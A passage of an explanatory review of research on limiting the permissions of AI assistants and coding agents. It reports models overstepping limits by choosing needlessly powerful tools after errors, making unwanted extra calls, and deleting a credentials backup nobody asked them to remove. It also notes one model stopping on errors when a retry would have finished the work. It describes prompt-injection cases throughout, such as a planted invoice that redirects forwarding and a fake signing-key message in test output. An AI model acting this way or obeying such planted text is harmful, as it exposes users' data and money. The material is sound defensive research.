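| Delete the supplier's email | Refuses, or asks for a broader scope | Asks the user |
| Forward an invoice with false bank details to accounting | Permits | Permits |

MiniScope stops only the deletion, because the leaks use the read and send permissions that the user approved. Choosing "Allow once" might stop a second message, but not a single message in which the assistant replaces accounting's address with the attacker's. A session lock that limits the assistant to the supplier's messages would keep it from reading the salary letters, but wouldn't check where it sends the invoice.

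PAuth stops both leaks if the user reads the prompts. It can permit the legitimate call without a prompt because forwarding needs only a message and an address. If the assistant also wrote a covering note, the service couldn't predict the wording. PAuth represents any value a language model produces with a placeholder that matches nothing, so the service would ask the user. The same would happen with every reply the assistant composes, so PAuth suits payments and forwarding better than ordinary correspondence.

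### Setting permissions before the assistant reads

The invoice example assumes that the assistant plans everything at the start, but many assistants plan again after seeing the result of each step. After reading the invoice, such an assistant might submit a new plan that includes the planted instructions, and MiniScope would calculate the smallest set of scopes for the attacker's plan. The user would then have to notice that something was wrong. PAuth avoids this by having each service derive its rules from the signed request alone. As Mellafe Zuvic explains more generally, if the model writes its own permissions after reading an injection, the same text can corrupt both the call and the rule meant to check it.

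*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) applies this principle to coding agents in a system called CapScope. Before the agent reads any file, a separate model call receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. It proposes which files the task may read or change and which commands it may run. Ordinary code checks the proposal and sets it as the limit for the whole task. When the main agent hands work to a sub-agent, CapScope gives the sub-agent only part of that authority.

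In the researchers' example, a user asks an AI assistant to fix some failing tests. One sub-agent runs the tests and another edits the code. An attacker has planted a message in the test output claiming that a signing key has changed and giving the attacker's own key as the replacement. The sub-agent that reads the message has no permission to change files, so CapScope blocks the edit. The other sub-agent keeps the permission it needs to make the repair.

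The researchers compared four arrangements on five small Python repairs, with the attack planted in five different places and three trials of each combination.

| Arrangement | Attacks carried out | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of dangerous actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, set before reading | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
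| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

Setting the policy before reading helped, but the attack still succeeded in 33 of 75 runs when all the agents shared that policy. The repair required permission to edit code, and the sub-agent that read the planted text had that permission too. Most of the improvement came when CapScope gave each agent separate permissions. The model still proposed the planted action in 34 of the CapScope runs, so the low attack success rate in those runs doesn't mean the model recognized the attacks.

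CapScope took about twice as long as running without restrictions, partly because the model often kept trying after a refusal. Two of its seven failed repairs failed because the ceiling left out permission to edit the code. The test used one inexpensive model and tiny projects, and it didn't cover instructions hidden in file names, which the first model call reads. For the invoice, a similar design could let one sub-agent read the attachment but not send anything, and let another forward the attachment without reading it.

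*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, November 2026) describes a method that also sets permissions before the assistant starts reading, but for the kinds of mail, calendar and banking tools that connectors offer. A language model turns the request and a list of all available tools into an "intent graph". Each step in the graph lists the permitted tools and sometimes conditions on their arguments, and links between steps set their order. Ordinary code then checks each call in a few millionths of a second. For example, when a user asks who is invited to an event, the graph contains calendar and contact lookups. If the event's description tells the assistant to send an email, the check blocks the call because the graph has no sending tool.

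Shavit applied the checks to logs of GPT-4o, an older model, on AgentDojo. The figures below are for 76 tasks he kept out of the system's development.

| Checks applied | Attacks that still succeed | Legitimate tasks with a flagged call |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | None |
| Permitted tools | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Permitted tools and arguments | 5.5% | 32.9% |
| All checks, including order | 3.3% | 40.4% |

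The list of permitted tools provides most of the protection. Each further check stops fewer additional attacks and interrupts many more legitimate tasks. In a simpler defense included with AgentDojo, a model selects the relevant tools before the assistant starts. This defense allowed 6.5 per cent of attacks without reducing the number of tasks completed.

Shavit recovered some of the lost usefulness by not checking calls that only read the user's own data. When the system checked the tools and arguments of all other calls, it blocked 8.8 per cent of legitimate tasks outright, and 4.3 per cent of attacks reached a harmful step. The system still had to check calls that open web pages, to prevent leaks like ShadowLeak. When Shavit exempted those calls from the full set of checks, the share of attacks that reached a harmful step rose from 2.0 to 5.8 per cent.

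These results come from replaying old logs, so they don't show how an assistant would respond to a refusal. Shavit also tried 20 live runs with the newer GPT-5.2, and none of the attacks worked even without a defense. The percentages therefore come from a model that is easier to mislead than current ones. But those runs used one standard attack that wasn't adapted to the model.

### When the request is a poor guide

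Deriving permissions from the request keeps planted text from influencing the rules, but the rules can only be as good as the request and its translation. Sharma and colleagues argue that a mistranslation will nearly always cause an unnecessary prompt, because a wrong rule is unlikely to match the attacker's account number by chance. This argument seems right for attacks but is less reassuring about honest mistakes, since the assistant and the service both use language models and may misread a request in the same way. If both take "the latest invoice" to mean the last to arrive, when the user meant the one with the latest date, the assistant will send the wrong invoice without prompting the user.

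Such errors are easy to miss, as one of the published examples shows. A user who has moved house gives her new landlord's account number and asks the bank to update her rent payment. The slice looks for a standing order that already pays the new landlord, but her existing order would normally still pay the old one. Unless the test data differed, the bank would find nothing to update and would ask her about a legitimate change. Two of the researchers inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and judged them faithful.

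The same request includes a refund of "that 10.00 I just got from my friend". The slice finds a recent incoming payment of 10.00 and returns the money to whoever sent it, without checking that the sender is the friend. If someone else had sent the same amount, the bank might approve a refund to the wrong person.

Many requests don't contain enough detail to check the arguments. In Shavit's graphs, 61 per cent of the steps left the arguments unconstrained for this reason. A system can leave such values open, as Shavit's does, which adds risk, or ask the user, as PAuth does, which interrupts her more often.

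Sometimes the missing value is in content the assistant has yet to read. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the invoice to the contact named in a shared file. PAuth can't predict that address, so the mail service will prompt the user. To avoid the prompt, the assistant can read the file first and rewrite the request with the address highlighted for the user to sign. But an assistant misled by planted text could insert the attacker's address. The user's review would then be the only protection, and she may not know the right address, since she asked the assistant to find it. PAuth's designers list careful review of every request among the system's trust assumptions.

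*ToolFence* (2026) describes rules that depend on where a value comes from. A rule may require an argument to appear word for word in the user's request, or require the assistant to copy it from a particular tool's output. For example, a rule could accept accounting's address from the company directory but not from the text of an invoice. This works if strangers can't edit the directory, but it doesn't help when the user wants to write to an address that appears only in a stranger's message. An envelope has a similar limit, because a mail service's signature proves that the service returned the message, not that its contents are true.

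Finally, an attack can stay within the task. In the three CapScope runs where the attack succeeded, the agent had permission to take the harmful action, either because its grant was wider than the work required or because planted text had influenced which permissions it received. Surapani and colleagues add that existing designs don't adequately limit the combined effect of many individually authorized calls. A single authorized call can also do harm. If an attacker takes over the supplier's mailbox and sends an invoice with his own bank details, the user's request is still genuine, and the assistant should forward that invoice to accounting. Accounting could catch the fraud by comparing the details with earlier invoices or phoning the supplier on a known number.

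## Why the smallest sufficient grant is hard to find

MiniScope and PAuth derive permissions from a request the user has already made. Most connectors receive their grant earlier, when the user presses "connect" without knowing what she will ask for next month. She can approve everything she might need, which gives an attacker the kind of access seen in the GitHub and Gmail cases, or approve very little and be interrupted later.

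Even when a request is clear, the smallest sufficient grant is hard to choose in advance because the assistant discovers some steps as it works. *Lingering Authority* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has to carry a timeout setting from one file into another. At first, the agent needs only the first file, one test and permission to run that test. It needs the second file later, and it never needs a plausible-looking note about packaging. A fixed list of permitted files either gives the agent access to the second file for the whole job or stops it before it can finish.

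Users also seldom say what an assistant must leave alone. In an example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), four coding agents received a casual request to tidy a folder that held project files, two junk files and an old backup of credentials. Three deleted the backup, although nobody had attacked them. Tidying requires permission to delete files, so a shorter list of permitted actions would not have saved the backup. The grant would have had to name the files, but the user wanted the agent to work out which ones were junk.

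### What a prompt or a refusal costs

When a grant is too small, either the user gets a prompt or the assistant has to manage without the permission. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. Careful users would have approved the same share if 93 per cent of the requests were reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove that these users were careless. Only the approval rate for harmful requests could show whether they were, and the vendor's figure doesn't include that rate separately.

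The figure does suggest how approval fatigue can develop, since nearly every prompt gets the same answer. Suppose a user answers 20 prompts a day and one in 2,000 comes from planted text, so she meets an attack about once every hundred days. If she takes ten seconds to read each prompt properly, she spends about five and a half hours on harmless prompts for each attack she might catch. Narrowing the grant adds prompts for legitimate calls without adding attacks, so she has less reason to read each one carefully.

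Under the PAuth design of Sharma and colleagues, the user has to make a decision about every mismatch. A system that refuses silently doesn't prompt her, but the assistant may then fail at work she wanted done. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes Boundary-Bench, which measures this effect by running existing coding tasks with and without limits on network access, files and privileges. The agent isn't told about the limits, so it discovers each one when it blocks an action.

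### Two sufficient grants, neither of them smaller

Suppose someone knew in advance every operation a task would involve. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, shows that there might still be no single smallest grant. The study treats a task as a set of operations and uses the services' own tables to find which operations each scope permits. The definitions are as follows:

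```
reach of F:           every operation that at least one scope in F permits
F is sufficient:      its reach includes every operation in the task
F is smaller than G:  G's reach includes all of F's reach, and more
F is minimal:         F is sufficient, and no sufficient grant is smaller
```

Suppose a task needs only operation 1. Scope A permits operations 1 and 2, while scope B permits 1 and 3. Both are sufficient, and if no scope permits operation 1 alone, both are minimal. Each permits something the other doesn't, so neither is smaller. Xu calls such grants incomparable. Choosing between A and B requires judging whether operation 2 or operation 3 would do more harm if misused, and the task doesn't determine which.

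For example, BigQuery, Google's service for storing and analysing large amounts of data, has two minimal grants for a program that needs to read a project's metadata.

| | "bigquery" | "cloud-platform.read-only" |
|---|---|---|
| Methods permitted | 286 | 565 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |
| Methods counted as changing something | 144 | 61 |

With the "bigquery" scope, a misled assistant could alter or delete data, but in fewer services. With the wider scope, which Google describes as read-only, it could do less damage but read much more. A company that fears sabotage more than leaks would therefore choose the wider scope. However, Xu counts 61 of that scope's methods as changing something. The count relies mostly on the type of web request each method uses, so it may include some calls that only read.

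Google could remove this dilemma by publishing a scope that permits only what both existing scopes allow. Xu points out that a vendor can in principle do this for any pair of competing grants. But few vendors offer a credential that is narrow and also permits few changes, and an assistant's developer has to choose from the scopes that exist.

### How often the choice arises

Xu looked for such conflicts in the tables for 517 Google APIs and for Microsoft Graph, which programs use to access Microsoft 365 mail, files and other data.

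| Permissions | Tasks | Tasks with no single smallest grant |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, for a signed-in user's work account | 493 | 29.8% |
| Graph, for an application acting on its own | 450 | 30.7% |
| Graph, for a personal account | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, tasks built around one resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |

The highest figure rests on only 24 tasks. More importantly, Xu built all the tasks from the tables, for example by taking every operation on one kind of resource, rather than collecting them from people using assistants. The percentages therefore describe how the two companies have divided up their permissions, not how often a user's request will run into the problem. Users' requests may mostly have a clear minimum grant or mostly lack one.

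The same conflicts also recur, with only 24 different sets of competing grants across the 90 affected Google tasks. The study is a single-author preprint, but the tables are public, so other researchers can repeat the counts.

When a task has more than one minimal grant, those grants can differ greatly in how many operations they allow. To edit a message in a Microsoft Teams channel, a program can use a minimal grant that allows 6 operations or another that allows 265. For managing projects in Firebase, Google's platform for building apps, the minimal grants range from 248 operations to 12,247. A developer who checks only whether a grant is minimal would accept any of these.

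Microsoft rates its permissions from 1 to 4, but the ratings often don't help in choosing between grants. Two minimal grants for listing and creating OAuth permission grants are both rated 4, although one reaches 355 endpoints (addresses that accept requests) and the other reaches 11. In Graph's two main modes, both grants have the same rating in between 67 and 74 per cent of pairs where neither contains the other. The ratings are also the same in 61 per cent of pairs where one grant clearly contains the other. Much of the problem is therefore that four levels are too few.

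Asking for scopes one at a time, as MCP recommends, does not seem to make the smallest sufficient grant much harder to find. Xu simulated 23,448 Google workflows of two to eight methods. A program that took the narrowest available option at each step ended up with the smallest grant for the whole workflow at least 98.8 per cent of the time. The program still has to choose well at each step, and the permissions it collects need to expire afterwards.

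MiniScope settles such choices with its cost formula and shows the user only the result. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. This would suit an administrator who sets up a connector once, but a user in the middle of a task would have to compare two lists of technical permissions, which is harder than answering the prompts people already approve by habit.

### Do models choose the smaller grant?

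If users can't choose well, perhaps the assistant can choose for them. Xu gave six frontier models 285 Graph tasks, each with a shuffled list of sufficient grants, some minimal and some larger, and told them to choose the grant that added the least authority. The models picked a minimal one in 99.0 per cent of 1,708 decisions.

That result looks less impressive when judged by how much the chosen grants permit. Xu scored each grant by how many operations it permits, how many of those change something, how many services it reaches and whether it reaches administrative functions. In 22.1 per cent of decisions, another option was better than the model's choice on at least one of these measures and no worse on the rest. This can happen even when the model's choice is minimal. Suppose grant P permits ten operations, five of which change data, and grant Q permits four, one of which changes data.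 If Q includes a single operation that P lacks, both can be minimal, but most people would prefer Q.

Models choose better when they see the number of operations for each permission. In another test, where every option was minimal, models that saw only the permissions' names picked the one with the fewest operations 54.6 per cent of the time. When Xu added the number of operations beside each name, this rose to 79.9 per cent.

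*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse behaviour. In each of its 544 simulated scenarios, a model has three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can do the job. The paper's example is a simple calendar question, which a model can answer with a tool that reads the calendar or one that can also open the user's emails and files. The ordinary tools at first return temporary errors, such as a lost connection. A choice counts as over-privileged if the model uses a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30 per cent of scenarios, and Qwen3-8B, a small model, did so in 64.9 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent.

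GPT-5.2 mostly turned to powerful tools after temporary errors. It started with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after one ordinary tool failed and in 35 after two failed. A lost connection gives no reason to think that a tool lacks permission, yet the model responded as if more authority might help.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran all 544 scenarios with eight models. They varied the errors and the instructions, which helps explain why the two earlier results look so different.

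| Test | Told to limit its authority? | Do ordinary tools fail at first? | Needlessly powerful choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, six frontier models | Yes | No | 1.0% |
| Parkinson and colleagues, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B | Yes | No | 3.9% and 0.4% |
| The same two models | No | No | 8.1% and 6.1% |
| The same two models | Yes | Yes | 29.8% and 21.3% |
| The same two models | No | Yes | 56.6% and 63.4% |

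With a clear instruction and working tools, even these smaller models come close to the 1 per cent in Xu's test. Rates are high when the model has a job to finish and something goes wrong. The last two rows understate the problem because they exclude cases where a model tried every ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one.

The rate of over-privileged choices depends on the set-up. Llama-3.1-8B made them in 55.9 per cent of scenarios in the original study but 12.9 per cent in the rerun, where it often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist. Ten frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also showed substantial over-privilege on the FORTIS benchmark, according to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026).

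### Telling the model how powerful its tools are

Parkinson and colleagues mainly tested whether labels would help. They added the type of access (read, write or administer) and a privilege score from 1 to 10 to each tool's description. The labels reduced the rate of over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points. Labels in the same format about response times didn't reduce that rate for any model, so the effect came from the information about privilege.

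However, labels alone often only delayed the choice of a powerful tool. In a scenario about publishing an article, Qwen3.5-397B without labels tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful tool. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools before using the same powerful one. With both labels and an instruction to use the least privilege and retry failed tools, it retried the first tool successfully.

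Qwen3.5-397B completed 18.8 per cent of all scenarios without any powerful tool. That share rose to 21.5 per cent with labels, and to 51.1 per cent with labels and the instruction. This was the largest gain. Labels can't force a model to comply, and their author must be trustworthy, since a malicious connector could describe its own tools as harmless.

A low rate of over-privilege doesn't always mean a model handles authority well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made an over-privileged choice in 1.5 per cent of scenarios but completed only 19.9 per cent of them. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Stopping is safe, and some users would prefer it, but a second attempt with any ordinary tool would have completed the task. When given the instruction, which recommends retrying, Claude completed 32.0 per cent of scenarios.

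Training can reduce over-privilege if it targets that behaviour. When Yang and colleagues applied an existing method that trains models to refuse harmful requests, one small model's over-privilege rate fell slightly, from 68.8 to 62.5 per cent, but another's rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. Refusing a criminal request is evidently a different skill from choosing a less powerful tool for an innocent one. When the researchers rewarded models for staying with ordinary tools, Qwen3-8B's rate fell sharply, to 27 per cent, with little loss on general tests. A model with that rate still needs external limits.

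*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* tests whether a model can write those limits itself before the work begins. In 120 terminal tasks, the model reads the instruction, looks at the environment and lists which files the agent may read, change or run. The researchers then check whether the task still works and whether an attack does. Models made errors in both directions, granting access the task didn't need while leaving out access it did. They did better when they first wrote a broad policy and then tightened it. (The benchmark is called AuthBench, like the unrelated one for PAuth.)

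Xu also quotes this work's caution that the instruction alone doesn't determine what access an agent needs. Two agents may solve the same task in different ways and need different files, so a policy that suits one may block the other.

### Vague requests and extra calls

The studies of tool privilege examine whether a model picks a tool that is too powerful, while *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines whether it calls too many. If a user says "check my balance", a banking assistant needs one call, but it may also fetch the user's transactions, savings and card details. Each extra call exposes private data and brings in more text that might contain an attacker's instructions.

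The benchmark, OverAct, has 720 requests across eight areas such as banking, health and email, with six tools in each area. Every request comes in precise, moderate and vague wordings that need the same tools. OverAct compares the tools a model calls with the smallest set that satisfies the literal wording of the request. Averaged over all wordings, the seven models called between 1.18 and 2.39 times as many tools as necessary. They called almost exactly the necessary number for precise requests and about 2.7 times that number for vague ones.

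This fits the earlier results. Xu's test resembled a precise request, since the task was fully specified and the model only had to choose. When a request is vague, the model has to guess what the user wants, and it tends to err on the side of more access.

Some of those guesses are helpful. Human judges rated 71.2 per cent of 340 extra calls unwanted, 17.0 per cent neutral and 11.8 per cent wanted. The wanted share was higher for vague requests, at 15.6 per cent. A user who asks "how are my finances?" may be glad of more than one number. The benchmark's strict reading therefore overstates the harm somewhat, but most of the extra calls were unwanted.

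Zhang and colleagues also tried giving the models a list of permitted tools. When the list contained exactly the necessary tools, the models stopped using unnecessary ones and still called 95 per cent of those they needed. But when the researchers added unnecessary tools to the list, the models used them roughly in proportion to the number added. An approximately correct list therefore gives limited protection, and writing an exact one requires knowing in advance which tools the task needs.

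Without that knowledge, every remedy had a drawback. Telling models to ask for clarification almost eliminated extra calls but reduced the share of necessary tools called to 74 per cent. The benchmark's scoring is strict here because it counts a question as a failure to act, whereas a real user could answer it.

Another method, SelfAudit, has the model justify each planned call from the user's words and then remove the calls it can't justify. On moderate and vague requests, it cut the exposure of unnecessary private data by 43 per cent, while the share of necessary tools called fell from 94 to 89 per cent. Asking for justifications without the removal step increased the exposure by 9 per cent, because the models treated their reasons as permission. All these figures describe only which tools the models chose to call, since the benchmark doesn't run the tools or check that the user got a correct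 answer.

### How much finished work a smaller grant costs

*PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that looks for tools an assistant doesn't need. The system runs a task in a sandbox (a test environment it can reset), removes some of the tools and checks whether the assistant can still finish. It trains a model on the results to predict which other tools can be removed.

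In one example, an assistant finds a failed software release in the logs and files a bug report. It has 47 tools and completes the task 93 per cent of the time. Its success rate falls to 5 per cent without the tool that reads files from cloud storage, and to 8 per cent without the tool that creates reports. The assistant uses a command-line terminal in 31 per cent of its runs, so an administrator who looks only at past use might keep it. But removing the terminal makes no clear difference to the success rate, because the assistant can read a copy of the logs in cloud storage instead.

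PRISM then groups similar tasks into roles, each with its own set of tools. When a new request arrives, a router reads it and assigns a role before the assistant starts. If the choice of role is uncertain, the router grants only the tools that the two most likely roles share and prompts the user about the rest. This happened in 6.8 per cent of sessions.

The PRISM evaluation used 325 simulated tasks with 160 tools. In the table, "blast radius" means the share of high-risk tools an attacker can reach from the worst starting point. The attacker can move from one tool to another if the first tool's output can feed the second.

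| Method | Tasks completed | Tools available, on average | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 79.4% | 45.7 | 100% |
| RoleMiner, with roles based on past use | 64.2% | 21.4 | 58.6% |
| Progent, with policies written by hand | 76.3% | 14.0 | 33.8% |
| PRISM | 78.2% | 9.9 | 15.9% |

PRISM removed more than three quarters of the assistant's tools, and the assistant lost the ability to complete only about one task in eighty, so most of its access was unnecessary. With RoleMiner, the assistant kept more than twice as many tools as with PRISM but completed far fewer tasks. Which tools an administrator removes therefore matters more than how many.

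Further reductions lower task completion more. When PRISM's failure tolerance was varied, the results ranged from 76.4 per cent of tasks completed with a blast radius of 14.2 per cent to 79.1 per cent completed with a blast radius of 21.8 per cent. Technical criteria alone can't determine the best point in that range, because a bank might accept more failed tasks than a student organizing her notes would.

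PRISM also reduced the damage from prompt injection. An assistant with full access took at least one high-risk action in 58.2 per cent of 486 AgentDojo attacks, compared with 6.1 per cent under PRISM. Most of the remaining failures occurred when the task itself required permission to make changes. Like MiniScope, PRISM doesn't check the arguments of a permitted call.

PRISM's small loss of completed work may not carry over to a personal assistant. PRISM could practise beforehand on the same kinds of tasks, in simulations simpler than a real mailbox or company network, and the tests used older models such as GPT-4o. Shavit's list of permitted tools, derived from the request alone, flagged calls in a much larger share of legitimate tasks. The two results measure different things, but practice probably explains part of the gap. Luo, Shen and colleagues expect more failures and more prompts when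 users ask for new kinds of work.

### Separate narrow assistants or one general assistant

PRISM's roles (between six and seven on average) amount to a set of narrow assistants with a router in front. A developer could also build such assistants separately, such as one that reads invoices, one that schedules meetings and one that reviews code.

A narrow assistant's job is known before anyone approves its access, which is also what made OAuth's printing service manageable. The developer can come close to the exact permission list that worked so well in OverAct, and the user can judge whether an invoice reader has any reason to send mail. The user also sees fewer prompts, so each one is more informative.

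Dividing the work between agents also keeps strangers' text away from powerful tools. The most direct evidence for doing this is the small CapScope test by Bouras and colleagues, in which giving each agent its own permissions stopped most of the attacks that a shared policy allowed.

The main argument for a general assistant is that people's tasks cross these boundaries. A user may want to find a contract in her mail, compare it with a file in Drive and put the renewal date in her calendar. Five services have 31 combinations, and few people would set up an assistant for each. She could use several narrow assistants and carry the information between them herself, but she would be doing much of the work she wanted to delegate. Many users would probably create one assistant with access to everything.

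Developers can add a coordinator that divides the task among specialists. In *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a planning agent gives each specialist a limited delegation, which the system checks whenever the specialist tries to open a document or repository. But the coordinator's own permissions then need close attention. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes five fixed levels of permission. An agent at the lowest level can read and search but not run commands, while one at the highest, which is for top-level coordination, can use any tool. If a specialist's report passes an attacker's instructions to an agent at the highest level, the attack has as much reach as it would with a single general assistant.

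The alternative is to keep one assistant and change its permissions while it works. PORTICO, the system in *Lingering Authority*, would give the coding agent access to the second file when it reaches that step and remove it when the step ends. The agent may request only permissions that the task's rules already list as available on demand, so planted text can't be used to obtain any others. This solves the timing problem, but someone still has to foresee which extra permissions the task might need. If nobody foresaw a permission, the system must ask the user or refuse the request.

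The better choice therefore depends largely on whether the task repeats and whether a user is present. A nightly job suits a narrow assistant, because its owner can find out in advance what access it needs, perhaps by removing tools as PRISM does, and nobody is there to answer prompts. One-off work with the user present suits a general assistant that starts with little access and asks for more, since the user at least knows what she just asked it to do.

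A general assistant can also borrow the main advantage of narrow ones by leaving strangers' messages to a sub-agent that can only read.
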